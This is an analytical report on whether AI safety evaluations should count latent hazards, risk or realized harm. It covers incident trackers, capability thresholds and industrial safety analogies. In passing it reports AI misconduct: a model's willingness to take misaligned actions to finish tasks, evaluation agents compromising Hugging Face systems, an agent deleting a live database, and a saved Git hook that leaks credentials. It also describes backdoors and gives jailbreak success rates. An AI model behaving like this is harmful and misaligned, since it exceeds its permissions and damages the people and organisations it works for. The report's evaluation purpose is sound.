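# Latent hazards and realized harm: what AI safety evaluations should count

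## Hazard, risk and harm, and what AI evaluations measure

AI safety evaluations are tests that developers, government institutes and outside researchers run on an AI system to find out whether it is dangerous. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and which safeguards to add. Much of what the tests find has never hurt anybody. For example, a model may contain enough knowledge of chemistry to help a poisoner, or an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer largely by itself) may have saved an unsafe procedure in its files. These are latent hazards, which are present in the system or its stored files but have not caused harm so far.

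People disagree about whether safety measurements should count latent hazards. The disagreement is partly substantive, but it also arises because people use the words "hazard", "risk" and "harm" to mean different things.

### The engineering terms

Engineers who work on machines, chemicals and consumer goods have a settled vocabulary here. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that two international standards bodies publish for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a "potential source of harm". Nothing in that definition requires that harm has followed, or that it ever will. Exposure is contact between the hazard and whatever it could damage, or the conditions that would let it do so. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and in its simplest form it is a product:

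risk = probability of harm × severity of harm

A fault with a 1 in 100 chance per year of causing €50,000 of damage therefore carries a risk of €500 a year.

ISO/IEC write "combination" where this formula has a multiplication sign, and the looser word is probably wise. Multiplication is good enough for ordinary damage, but it treats a frequent scratch and an unlikely catastrophe as equal risks whenever their products match. It also breaks down when the harm is extreme. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity, and therefore the risk, would seem to be infinite.

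The probability has parts of its own. It depends on exposure to the hazard, on whether a hazardous event occurs, and on whether anyone can avoid or limit the damage. Treated as steps in a sequence, these give:

probability of harm = P(exposure) × P(hazardous event, given exposure) × P(nobody averts the harm, given the event)

This is why risk can change while the hazard stays the same. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the example of a chemical plant, where the risk of an explosion is greater if the plant is in a densely populated area. The location doesn't change the tanks or their contents.

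Finding a hazard therefore does not show that a product is unsafe. ISO/IEC holds that all products contain hazards, and it defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where "tolerable" depends partly on society's current values. An evaluator who reports only that a model contains something dangerous has not shown whether the risk is tolerable.

Some definitions of harm are broader than others. OPSS, the United Kingdom's product safety regulator, includes economic loss, and the OECD paper includes violations of human rights. A broader definition suits AI better, since a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match violates a person's rights without damaging health or property. Here, "harm" means actual damage to people, property, rights or the environment.

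### The OECD's "AI hazard" is usually an event

AI policy uses "hazard" differently. For the OECD, Perset and Aranda define an "AI incident" as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. They define an "AI hazard" as an event, circumstance or series of events that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident", and explicitly include near misses. In engineering, a hazard is something present, such as a frayed cable, whereas the OECD's hazards are mostly events, such as the cable sparking without starting a fire. The closest engineering term is "hazardous event".

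In the OECD paper, "circumstance" could include a standing condition, and a clarifying note locates hazards in elements of a system's design, training and operating context. The OECD's counting method leaves much less room for such conditions. Its public tally starts from news coverage, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A commercial service groups articles that report the same event, and language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter.

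A model has a backdoor if someone has trained into it a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. If nobody has ever supplied the trigger, an engineer still counts one hazard from the day training ends, while the monitor counts nothing until a news outlet runs a story. If one faulty saved procedure nearly deletes a company's database ten times and the press covers each occasion, the engineer again counts one hazard, but the monitor may count ten.

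Both counts are legitimate, but they change for different reasons. A rise in the OECD's hazard count could mean more dangerous systems, more use of the same systems, or more journalists covering the subject. The OECD considers the published events probably only a subset of those that occur. From here on, this report uses "hazard" in its engineering sense and calls an event that could have caused harm but did not a "near miss".

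### Three kinds of latent hazard

A stored capability is something a model can do if a person asks in the right way or adapts the model, whether or not it ever does. The standard example is knowledge that would help someone make a chemical weapon. Feakins and colleagues trace this knowledge to the training data, which include material on such topics and are too large for developers to clean completely. Developers therefore train the model to refuse and add other safeguards, which in engineering terms reduces the risk but leaves the hazard in place.

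A stored artifact is a file, tool, memory or saved procedure that outlives the task in which an AI system made it. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to write a Git hook, a small script that runs automatically when a programmer uses the version-control program Git. The hook sends local environment files, which often hold passwords and access keys, to a team address, and the user asks the agent to save it as the standard convention. Many tasks later, in a new session, the agent receives a request for only the standard hooks in a fresh copy of a project. It follows its saved procedure and writes a script that posts the private file to the outside address. Without the saved procedure, the same request has a safe result.

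A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. For example, a model might write sound code except that it leaves a security hole whenever a request names one particular company. That would be a backdoor if someone had trained it in on purpose, but a disposition can also arise from training without anyone intending it.

Exposure means something different for each of these. For a capability, it depends mainly on whether someone with bad intentions gets access to the model and gets past its refusals. For the Git hook, an innocent user with a task that resembles the old one is enough. For the disposition, the triggering condition has to occur, and a tester who doesn't know what it is may never produce it. The remedies also differ. An operator can quickly delete a file, but a capability or a disposition is stored in the model's numerical weights, where nobody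 can simply find the relevant line and remove it.

### What each instrument observes

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. It is meant to measure the hazard itself, but does so only indirectly. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is an inference about capability, because reading it as evidence presupposes a theory of what it means to be capable at the task. They also show that reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's modelling assumptions.

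A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do in given circumstances. It bears on the middle step of the sequence above, which is whether the hazardous event occurs once the conditions are present. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, gives a formal reason for measuring propensity separately from capability. In the usual statistical model of test-taking, more ability always raises the chance of success, but too much of a propensity can lead to failure just as too little can. For example, an adviser can be too cautious to recommend any investment, or reckless enough to recommend a ruinous one. The researchers therefore give each test item a lower and an upper limit, and predict success when the model's propensity falls between them. They found that when systems had similar capabilities but different propensities, their performance on tasks differed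 in predictable ways.

Tools for measuring AI propensities are still new. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, released rubrics and test items for 28 propensities, including risk aversion, need for power and Machiavellianism. One language model wrote the items, each with a target range on a seven-point scale, and another judged the range without seeing the target. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of 8,374 items and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. This comparison checks the items but does not estimate any system's propensities. The 28 propensities are also general traits similar to those in human psychology, so a score on one of them would not directly measure harm.

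AI developers also draw this line, but not always in the same place. *Building strong safety evaluations*, published in November 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, "rather than measuring specific capabilities". Under that definition, testing whether a model explains how to culture a dangerous pathogen when a user asks is a safety evaluation, but testing whether it could explain this is not. Nine months earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 had listed evaluations for dangerous capabilities among its "safety evaluations". Two statements that a model "passed its safety evaluations" may therefore refer to different kinds of tests, even when both come from the same company.

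The November definition also covers how likely a response is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be, as a measure of risk would. But Anthropic summarizes the test as whether the model did the right thing "given a specific input", which leaves out how often such inputs occur in real use. A bad propensity result therefore does not directly imply high risk, and Anthropic has reasoned this way about its own models. In an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, the company reported a willingness to take misaligned actions, meaning actions contrary to what its developers intend, to finish difficult tasks. It called this undesirable but judged that it did not imply a significantly elevated risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from severe misalignment confined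 to particular contexts is low, and one of these claims could be true and the other false.

Trials with human participants come closer to measuring harm. Researchers give some people access to an AI system and others only ordinary tools, set both groups the same task, and compare the results. The difference, called uplift, is how much more people can do with the system than with other tools. The task has to be a harmless substitute for the real one, so these trials still don't measure actual harm. Incident records, such as those in the AI Incident Database, instead cover real events that someone has noticed and reported.

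None of these instruments measures exposure in everyday use. Finding out how many users ask for help with a poison, or how often an agent reopens an unsafe file, requires usage logs, which mostly belong to the companies that run the systems.

### A thousand saved procedures

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking two questions about any safety evaluation, namely what the researchers actually measured and what claims that supports. A hypothetical example shows why these questions matter. A company's agent has saved 1,000 procedures, of which 20 are unsafe, meaning that following them could cause harm. Over one month, the agent retrieves 5 of the 20 while working, and 2 of those 5 cause damage.

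| Question | Answer | As a share |
|---|---|---|
| How many saved procedures are unsafe? | 20 | 2% of all 1,000 |
| How many unsafe procedures did the agent retrieve this month? | 5 | 25% of the unsafe ones |
| How many unsafe procedures caused damage this month? | 2 | 40% of those retrieved, 0.2% of all 1,000 |

The figure of 20 includes both latent hazards and the few that have already done damage, while 5 measures exposure and 2 measures realized harm. All three are correct, so one headline could read "2% of the agent's procedures are unsafe" and another "0.2% of the agent's procedures caused damage" without contradiction. Mao and colleagues designed their test environment to address this problem. They record separately whether an agent writes an unsafe procedure, whether a later task retrieves it, and whether harm follows, because a single final success rate for attacks would not show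 the step at which things went wrong.

The figures also behave differently over time. The 20 counts the unsafe files that exist at a given moment, so it falls as soon as an operator deletes one. It also depends on the threshold for "unsafe". Mao and colleagues had a language model rate each saved procedure from 1 to 5 for unsafe content and counted those rated 3 or higher. A threshold of 4 could have given a smaller number for the same files. The 5 and the 2 are totals for one month. If the agent runs for another month, both may rise even if nobody adds anything dangerous, and deleting all 20 files would not undo the damage already done.

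The table does not include risk, which is a further quantity. Suppose the two damaging procedures cost the company €1,000 each, so the month's realized harm is €2,000. Suppose also that one of the 15 procedures the agent never opened would erase the customer records, at a cost of €2 million, and that the agent has a 1 in 200 chance of retrieving and following it in any given month. The risk from that file is €10,000 a month, five times the realized harm. If the agent has no permission to access the customer records, the file carries almost no risk, but it still counts among the 20.

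The 1 in 200 is the weak point, because it is much easier to make up such a figure than to measure it. Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé make the general point in the OECD blog post *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (December 2026) that we may know advanced AI can assist with certain cyber tasks and still be unable to estimate how much more frequent or severe cyberattacks will become.

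There are three main views on what a safety evaluation should count. The first is that it should count hazards, recording a dangerous capability, file or disposition as soon as someone finds it, whether or not it has caused harm. The second is that it should count only harm that has happened, because counting anything else relies on a prediction that may be wrong. The third is that it should count risk, weighting each hazard by how likely it is to cause harm, given the exposure and safeguards around it, and by how bad that harm would be.

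## The case for counting hazards before any harm occurs

The main reason to count hazards before they cause harm is that some harms might happen once, quickly and irreversibly. Many AI harms are small and frequent, and a developer can learn from them. If a chatbot invents a refund policy, for example, a customer loses some money and the company fixes the problem. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could stand in for the few specialists able to develop new chemical or biological weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19, or more. A measure that counts only realized harm cannot help prevent the first use of such a weapon.

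A clean record is also weak evidence, because it may be luck. Suppose one chemical plant has a 1 in 50 chance of a major explosion each year and another has a 1 in 5,000 chance. The dangerous plant has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without an explosion, and the safe one has a 99.8% chance. Ten clean years therefore do little to distinguish the plants, since such a record is only about 1.2 times as likely at the safe plant, although the risk there is a hundred times smaller. AI developers usually have far less than ten years of evidence, since they often replace a model within months.

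Hazards can also be much easier to deal with before they cause harm. An operator who finds the unsafe Git hook described earlier can delete it in a second, but deleting it after it has posted the company's passwords won't get them back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues more broadly that developers' choices about training, testing and safeguards change the size of the risk from AI, so the odds of disaster aren't fixed like those of a dice roll. If so, someone has to find the hazards while those choices are still open. For a stored capability, though, early action usually means containing the hazard instead of deleting it.

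### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), documents how the refinery's good injury record hid the danger.

Workers were restarting a processing unit after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. The level indicator wrongly showed the level falling, and a high-level alarm failed to sound. The tower overflowed, the pressure opened three relief valves, and the liquid flowed into a blowdown drum, a vessel for emergency releases with a stack open to the air. It shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which a backfiring pickup truck probably ignited. The people who died were contractors working in and around temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close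 as 121 feet from the drum.

The drum was a well-documented latent hazard. Its design dated from the 1950s, and nobody had ever connected it to a flare, which would have burned off the vapour safely. In 1992 OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, cited a similar drum as unsafe, then withdrew the citation in a settlement. In 1997 Amoco, which then owned the refinery, replaced the drum with similar equipment and again left out the flare. BP's engineers proposed a flare connection in 2002, but the company chose a cheaper option.

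Meanwhile the injury figures looked good. A 2002 study of the site found personal safety excellent but identified deficiencies in training, leadership and the condition of equipment. An audit in 2003 reached much the same conclusion. That autumn the site's leader set goals that included the rate of recordable injuries, but BP didn't add a goal for completing process-safety work until early 2005. (Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases.) According to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, the Board's chair, Carolyn Merritt, said that BP judged safety by injuries to individuals, which mostly reflect slips, falls and vehicle accidents. Handrails and careful driving reduce those injuries but don't stop a pipe from thinning. OSHA tended to miss such hazards too, because it concentrated its inspections on workplaces with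 high injury rates.

Past harm at the Texas City refinery did give warning. The refinery had 23 deaths in the 30 years before the explosion. In 2004 alone, a ruptured pipe caused a fire that did $30 million of damage, and hot water and steam killed two workers. Anyone who had counted deaths and major fires instead of minor injuries would have had good reason to worry. Knowing about the hazards was not enough either. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that "Texas City kills someone" had been recorded as a key risk for 2005, yet the site had been cutting maintenance and capital spending for years. Texas City is therefore strong evidence against relying on one convenient harm statistic, but weaker evidence that a list of hazards would have saved anyone. The Board asked BP's executives to adopt new indicators of safety performance. Twenty years after the explosion, according to Safety+Health's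 *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion*, the Board counted the tracking of such indicators among the industry's significant advances.

James Reason, a British psychologist, had described the general pattern in *Human Error* (1990) and *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). Reason distinguishes active failures, which are mistakes by the people operating a system, from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers, managers and procedure writers built into it. Latent conditions can lie dormant for years until they combine with an active failure and a local trigger. At Texas City, closing the valve that should have drained the tower was an active failure. The missing flare, the faulty instruments, the badly placed trailers and the cuts to training were latent conditions, and the truck was the trigger. Reason's practical argument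 for looking for latent conditions is that inspectors can find a weakness such as a missing flare before an accident, whereas nobody can predict exactly which mistake an operator will make.

Reason thought that every organization has latent conditions, and compared them to pathogens that live in a body without making it ill. Finding a few therefore doesn't show that a plant is about to explode. Most are weaknesses in a defence, which is not quite the same as a hazard in the engineering sense. The hazard at Texas City was the flammable liquid, and the latent condition was the lack of anything to burn it off. In an AI model, the hazard might be knowledge of how to make a nerve agent, and the latent condition a refusal that a clever prompt can get around. An evaluator who follows Reason would have to test both the knowledge and the refusal.

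### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

The leading AI developers have built their safety policies around hazards that may not have hurt anyone yet. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer judges that a model could contribute to severe harm. Reaching it triggers extra safeguards, even if nobody has misused the model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in most company policies and conditions for halting development plans in eight.

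For its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum capabilities the model would need. It calls these thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The current version, from April, adds Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that could appear at lower levels of ability. Google also sets alert thresholds, meant to warn staff if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

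Past harm has a smaller role in Google's procedure. Once a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google considers the "historical incidence and severity of related events" when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, along with the effectiveness of safeguards and the abilities of other public models. If a model reaches none of the thresholds, Google deems its risk acceptable. The procedure therefore depends heavily on the tests, because if they miss a dangerous capability, Google may never begin the later steps that would have dealt with it.

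OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model with a Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release it.

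OpenAI first rated a model Critical in 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It tightened security, monitored the model's actions more closely, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones, and during that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI rated the model Critical on September 1. Two days later it released the model with stronger protections, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records.

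This example strongly supports counting hazards, but an actual security breach also influenced OpenAI. AI agents running one of its cyber evaluations had recently compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave both the breach and the early findings about Astra as reasons for slowing down, including a two-week pause in some training. It also acknowledged that its monitoring had not previously covered all training runs in which models used tools, a gap it closed after the breach.

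Acting on a hazard has drawbacks even if the harm would never have occurred. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company also accepts that restricting Astra's cyber abilities will block some legitimate work by organizations trying to repair their own security flaws. Such a restriction may therefore prevent some attacks while leaving other systems open to attack for longer.

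Anthropic takes the argument about timing furthest. Its policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. To meet the threshold, it is enough for the company to "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress, with automation plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if models ordinarily became 9 times more powerful in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, they would instead become about 81 times more powerful.

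*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The company reasoned that much of the available evidence lags behind events. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research that produced them is already over, and Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

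Outsiders can't easily check a count that includes hazards that don't fully exist yet. Zinner points out that the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects, or when. Even the evidence about past progress was hard to interpret. From figures in Anthropic's unredacted August report, METR calculated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

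A company must also decide what reaching a threshold commits it to do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The 2026 policy separates the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if one careful developer stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead over its competitors in highly capable AI. It can also choose to stop when no rule requires it. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports that the company announced on November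 30, 2026, that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

### Whether a risk is already a harm

The arguments so far treat hazards as important because of the harm they might cause. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that exposing people to a risk harms them even if nothing comes of it. Claire Finkelstein, a legal philosopher, defends this view in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003). She argues that people have an interest in not being exposed to risk, so exposure makes them worse off whether or not the injury follows. She likewise holds that a chance of a benefit is itself a benefit.

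Suppose a factory leak gives each of 1,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of cancer, and one of them falls ill. The ordinary view is that the leak harmed one person, but Finkelstein holds that it harmed all 1,000 and that the person who fell ill suffered a further harm. Finkelstein's view has some appeal, because most people would pay to avoid being one of the 1,000, and it seems odd to tell the other 999 that the factory did nothing to them.

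The usual reply is that an unrealized risk leaves nobody worse off. If a neighbour never falls ill, never learns of the leak and never changes any plans, it is hard to name anything that went worse in that person's life. Fear, medical check-ups and the cost of moving house are real harms, but they come from knowing about the risk, not from the risk alone. Thomas Rowe's *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* (2021) develops a similar objection. It argues that three recent defences of the claim that a risk of harm is itself a harm all fail, because a risk alone does not interfere with a person's interests in the way that a harm must. Rowe holds that this is so whether the risk is an objective chance or only reflects someone's evidence.

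Rowe's objection seems stronger to me for record-keeping, since counting a risk and its outcome as two harms makes figures hard to compare from year to year. But the objection does not make risky conduct acceptable. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still done something wrong, and the law can punish the driver without counting anyone as a victim.

Even if true, the stronger claim would give little support to counting hazards regardless of exposure. In Finkelstein's example, the neighbours are worse off because the chemical might reach them. A dangerous file that no agent can open exposes nobody, so it harms nobody even on this view. Finkelstein's argument therefore supports counting risks, which take exposure into account.

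### The objection from dose

The main objection to hazard lists is that they ignore dose. In the best-known case, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified processed meat as "carcinogenic to humans" in 2015. That category, Group 1, also contains tobacco smoking and asbestos, and some newspapers concluded that bacon was as dangerous as cigarettes.

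Processed meat is less dangerous than smoking, and IARC had not claimed otherwise. Its groups grade the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes. IARC's experts estimated that eating 50 grams of processed meat every day raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18%, which would raise a 5% lifetime risk to about 5.9%. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 15 to 30, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In the estimates that IARC cited, diets high in processed meat accounted for about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide and tobacco for about a million.

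The confusion matters more when a regulator acts on the list. Under the European Union's 2009 pesticide regulation, officials normally cannot approve a substance classified as a known or presumed human carcinogen unless people's exposure to it is negligible. In *Risk versus Hazard* (2011), the risk management scholar Ragnar Löfstedt found that European regulators based some decisions on hazard and others on risk, without a consistent principle, and he favoured putting more weight on risk. A ban based on hazard alone can remove a useful product that does almost no damage at real doses, and users may switch to a less carefully studied substitute.

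Defenders of hazard counts reply that identifying a hazard is only the first step in assessing risk. The US National Research Council set out the standard sequence in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). Assessors first ask whether a substance can cause harm, then how the harm varies with dose, then how much of the substance people encounter, and finally combine the answers into an estimate of risk. Without the first step, they would not know which doses to measure. The reply holds only if somebody carries out the remaining steps before making the decision.

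AI companies' thresholds avoid part of the problem because they include severity from the start. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level only if its abilities could open new routes to severe harm, so a trivial hazard would not qualify however strong the evidence. IARC puts an agent in Group 1 when the evidence is strong, even if the effect is small, whereas OpenAI restricted Astra because the possible effect was large, even though the evidence was still uncertain.

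Exposure is harder to capture. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, counts hazards on a large scale, with 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports in late 2026. Some of its benchmarks measure how often attempts to get around a model's safeguards succeed. In November, attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are more informative than a yes-or-no list, and Gray Swan could collect them without waiting for harm to occur.

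These figures are still rates per attempt, and the danger depends on how many attempts people make. If every attempt were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 51% chance of getting through at least once on the OpenAI model and 95% on Google's. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from failures and a company may close the account. The rates also leave out how many people want a chemical weapon and how much a successful answer would help them, which uplift trials can test.

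## The case for counting only harm that has happened

Safety work is meant to reduce the number of people who get hurt, so the most direct way to measure it is to count them. A list of dangerous capabilities and the rate at which attackers get past a model's safeguards are only proxies for that outcome. A proxy is useful if it rises and falls with the harm, but often nobody has checked whether it does.

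### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have a lot of experience with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that a trial uses in place of what patients care about, usually living longer or feeling better. Researchers use them because they give an answer sooner and with fewer patients.

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them in the hope of preventing deaths. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, researchers first confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to continue with it or take a placebo. Echt and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. Over an average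 of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs had more than doubled the death rate, even though they suppressed the extra beats that doctors were using as a surrogate for the risk of death.

An AI hazard score could mislead in the same way. Suppose a developer improves a model's score by training it to refuse more of the test prompts about poisons. If real poisoners phrase their requests differently, or use a library, the change prevents no poisonings and toxicologists lose a useful tool, but no one could tell this from the score alone.

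Some surrogates work. Doctors rely on blood pressure because many trials have found that drugs that lower it also prevent strokes. The heart drugs show that researchers have to check a surrogate against the real outcome before trusting it, so even someone who prefers to count AI hazards needs good data on harm. But the trial had two groups of known size, one of which didn't get the drug. AI incident records have no such groups, which causes most of the difficulties with counting AI harm.

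### Who leans this way

Supporters also argue that harm is harder to exaggerate than hazard, because the number of "unsafe" saved procedures depends on where a researcher sets the threshold, whereas a wrongful arrest either happened or didn't. They add that focusing on hypothetical risks draws attention away from existing harm. In 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, researchers known for criticizing large language models, objected that the letter dwelt on hypothetical risks and ignored harms from systems already in use, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told TIME that AI "is already causing real world harm" and that people can't fix failures without tracking them.

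Few people think that only harm that has happened should count. Gebru and her co-signatories also wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data, a precaution that doesn't depend on anyone having been hurt. The AI Incident Database accepts some events in which nobody was hurt.

### How two trackers collect cases

The AI Incident Database exists to make AI incidents less likely to recur, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Anyone can submit a published report, and human editors decide what it documents. Reports about the same event go into a single incident record. By May 2026 the database held 6,173 reports, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk its director gave at the US standards institute NIST (McGregor, 2026).

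The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. To decide whether a system is implicated, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The word "alleged" matters because the editors don't independently establish every fact.

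A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. If a robot thrashes about until a worker cuts the power, that is a near harm, but if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, it usually isn't. Editors normally exclude errors that stay inside testing, and they file potential harms separately as "issues". In one example from the AI Incident Database, researchers fooled image-recognition software by making small changes to street signs. This was not an incident because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. Most latent hazards would not count as incidents either.

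The OECD's automated monitor uses language models to label each news event and the individual articles about it, then gives the event the most common label among its articles. An event first labeled an incident is relabeled a hazard if two of its three articles are labeled hazards. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event.

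Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses the AI Incident Database as its main source, reports 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The annual number had stayed below 100 until 2022. The report also cites the OECD monitor, which recorded a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month, about eleven times the database's monthly rate for 2025. Stanford HAI explains that the database's human editors produce better records but work slowly and depend more on English-language media, while the OECD's multilingual software searches more widely. Because the gap is so large, neither total is a good measure of how much harm AI does.

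The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* also shows that harm counts can be inflated. One entry for December 1, 2026, combines real cyberattacks in Canada with a British test in which OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network. The machine-written explanation describes the simulated break-in as "realized harm". A breach of Canadian government networks has its own entry on the same day, so the monitor may have counted it twice. In July, the monitor classed a report that an AI model had replaced most of a company's programmers as an incident, although its entry described the report as anonymous and unverified.

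Still, the hazard label is looser than the incident label, which at least requires the software to find a claim that something happened. On that same December day, the monitor's hazards included a former OpenAI researcher's forecast of a collapse in asset prices and a plan to put a data centre into orbit. The more serious weakness of harm counts may be that they are easy to reduce, since a company that keeps no record of its failures will have a lower count than one that looks for them. McGregor pointed out in the talk that companies need to catalogue accidents to make better products, but that product liability makes this politically difficult.

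### Six routes to harm

The best argument for harm records is that they reveal problems nobody was testing for. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, identified six ways AI leads to harm. Hoffmann derived them from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, then checked them against a random sample of 200.

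| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| Misuse | A user turns an ordinary system to a harmful purpose | Forum users cloned celebrities' voices to make hateful recordings |
| Attack on an AI system | Someone exploits a weakness in the system | Hackers got around chatbots' safeguards to write malware |
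| AI failure | The system makes an error or gives biased results | An Arkansas program miscalculated home-care hours for over 19% of its beneficiaries |
| Failure of human oversight | The people checking the system don't catch its mistakes | Staff accepted voice-recognition results that led Britain to cancel thousands of visas |
| Integration harm | The system works as intended but does damage in its setting | A gunshot detector in Chicago drew police away from emergency calls |

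AI failures were the most common mechanism, occurring in 89 of the 200 incidents. In 48 others, Hoffmann could not distinguish harm by design from misuse, because outsiders usually can't see which model was involved. An incident could have more than one mechanism.

Tests of the model alone would miss some of these harms. In the British case, the software was meant to catch people who took English tests for someone else, and it flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Two reviewers had to agree before a test was invalidated, and they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The software was clearly faulty, but the harm also depended on reviewers trusting it. In Chicago, nothing malfunctioned. The detector led to about 70 police dispatches a day, twice as many as before, and officers took longer to reach people who had called for help.

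Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with how capable a model is. If so, tests of the most advanced models miss much of today's harm. But her evidence is examples of simple systems that hurt people, and she doesn't calculate a correlation. Simple systems could account for many incidents just because they are so common. The pattern may also be changing. Atherton (2026) noted a cluster of incidents involving AI agents in the *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April. In one, an agent reportedly deleted a company's live database while working on a task in the company's test environment.

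### Press attention and the missing denominator

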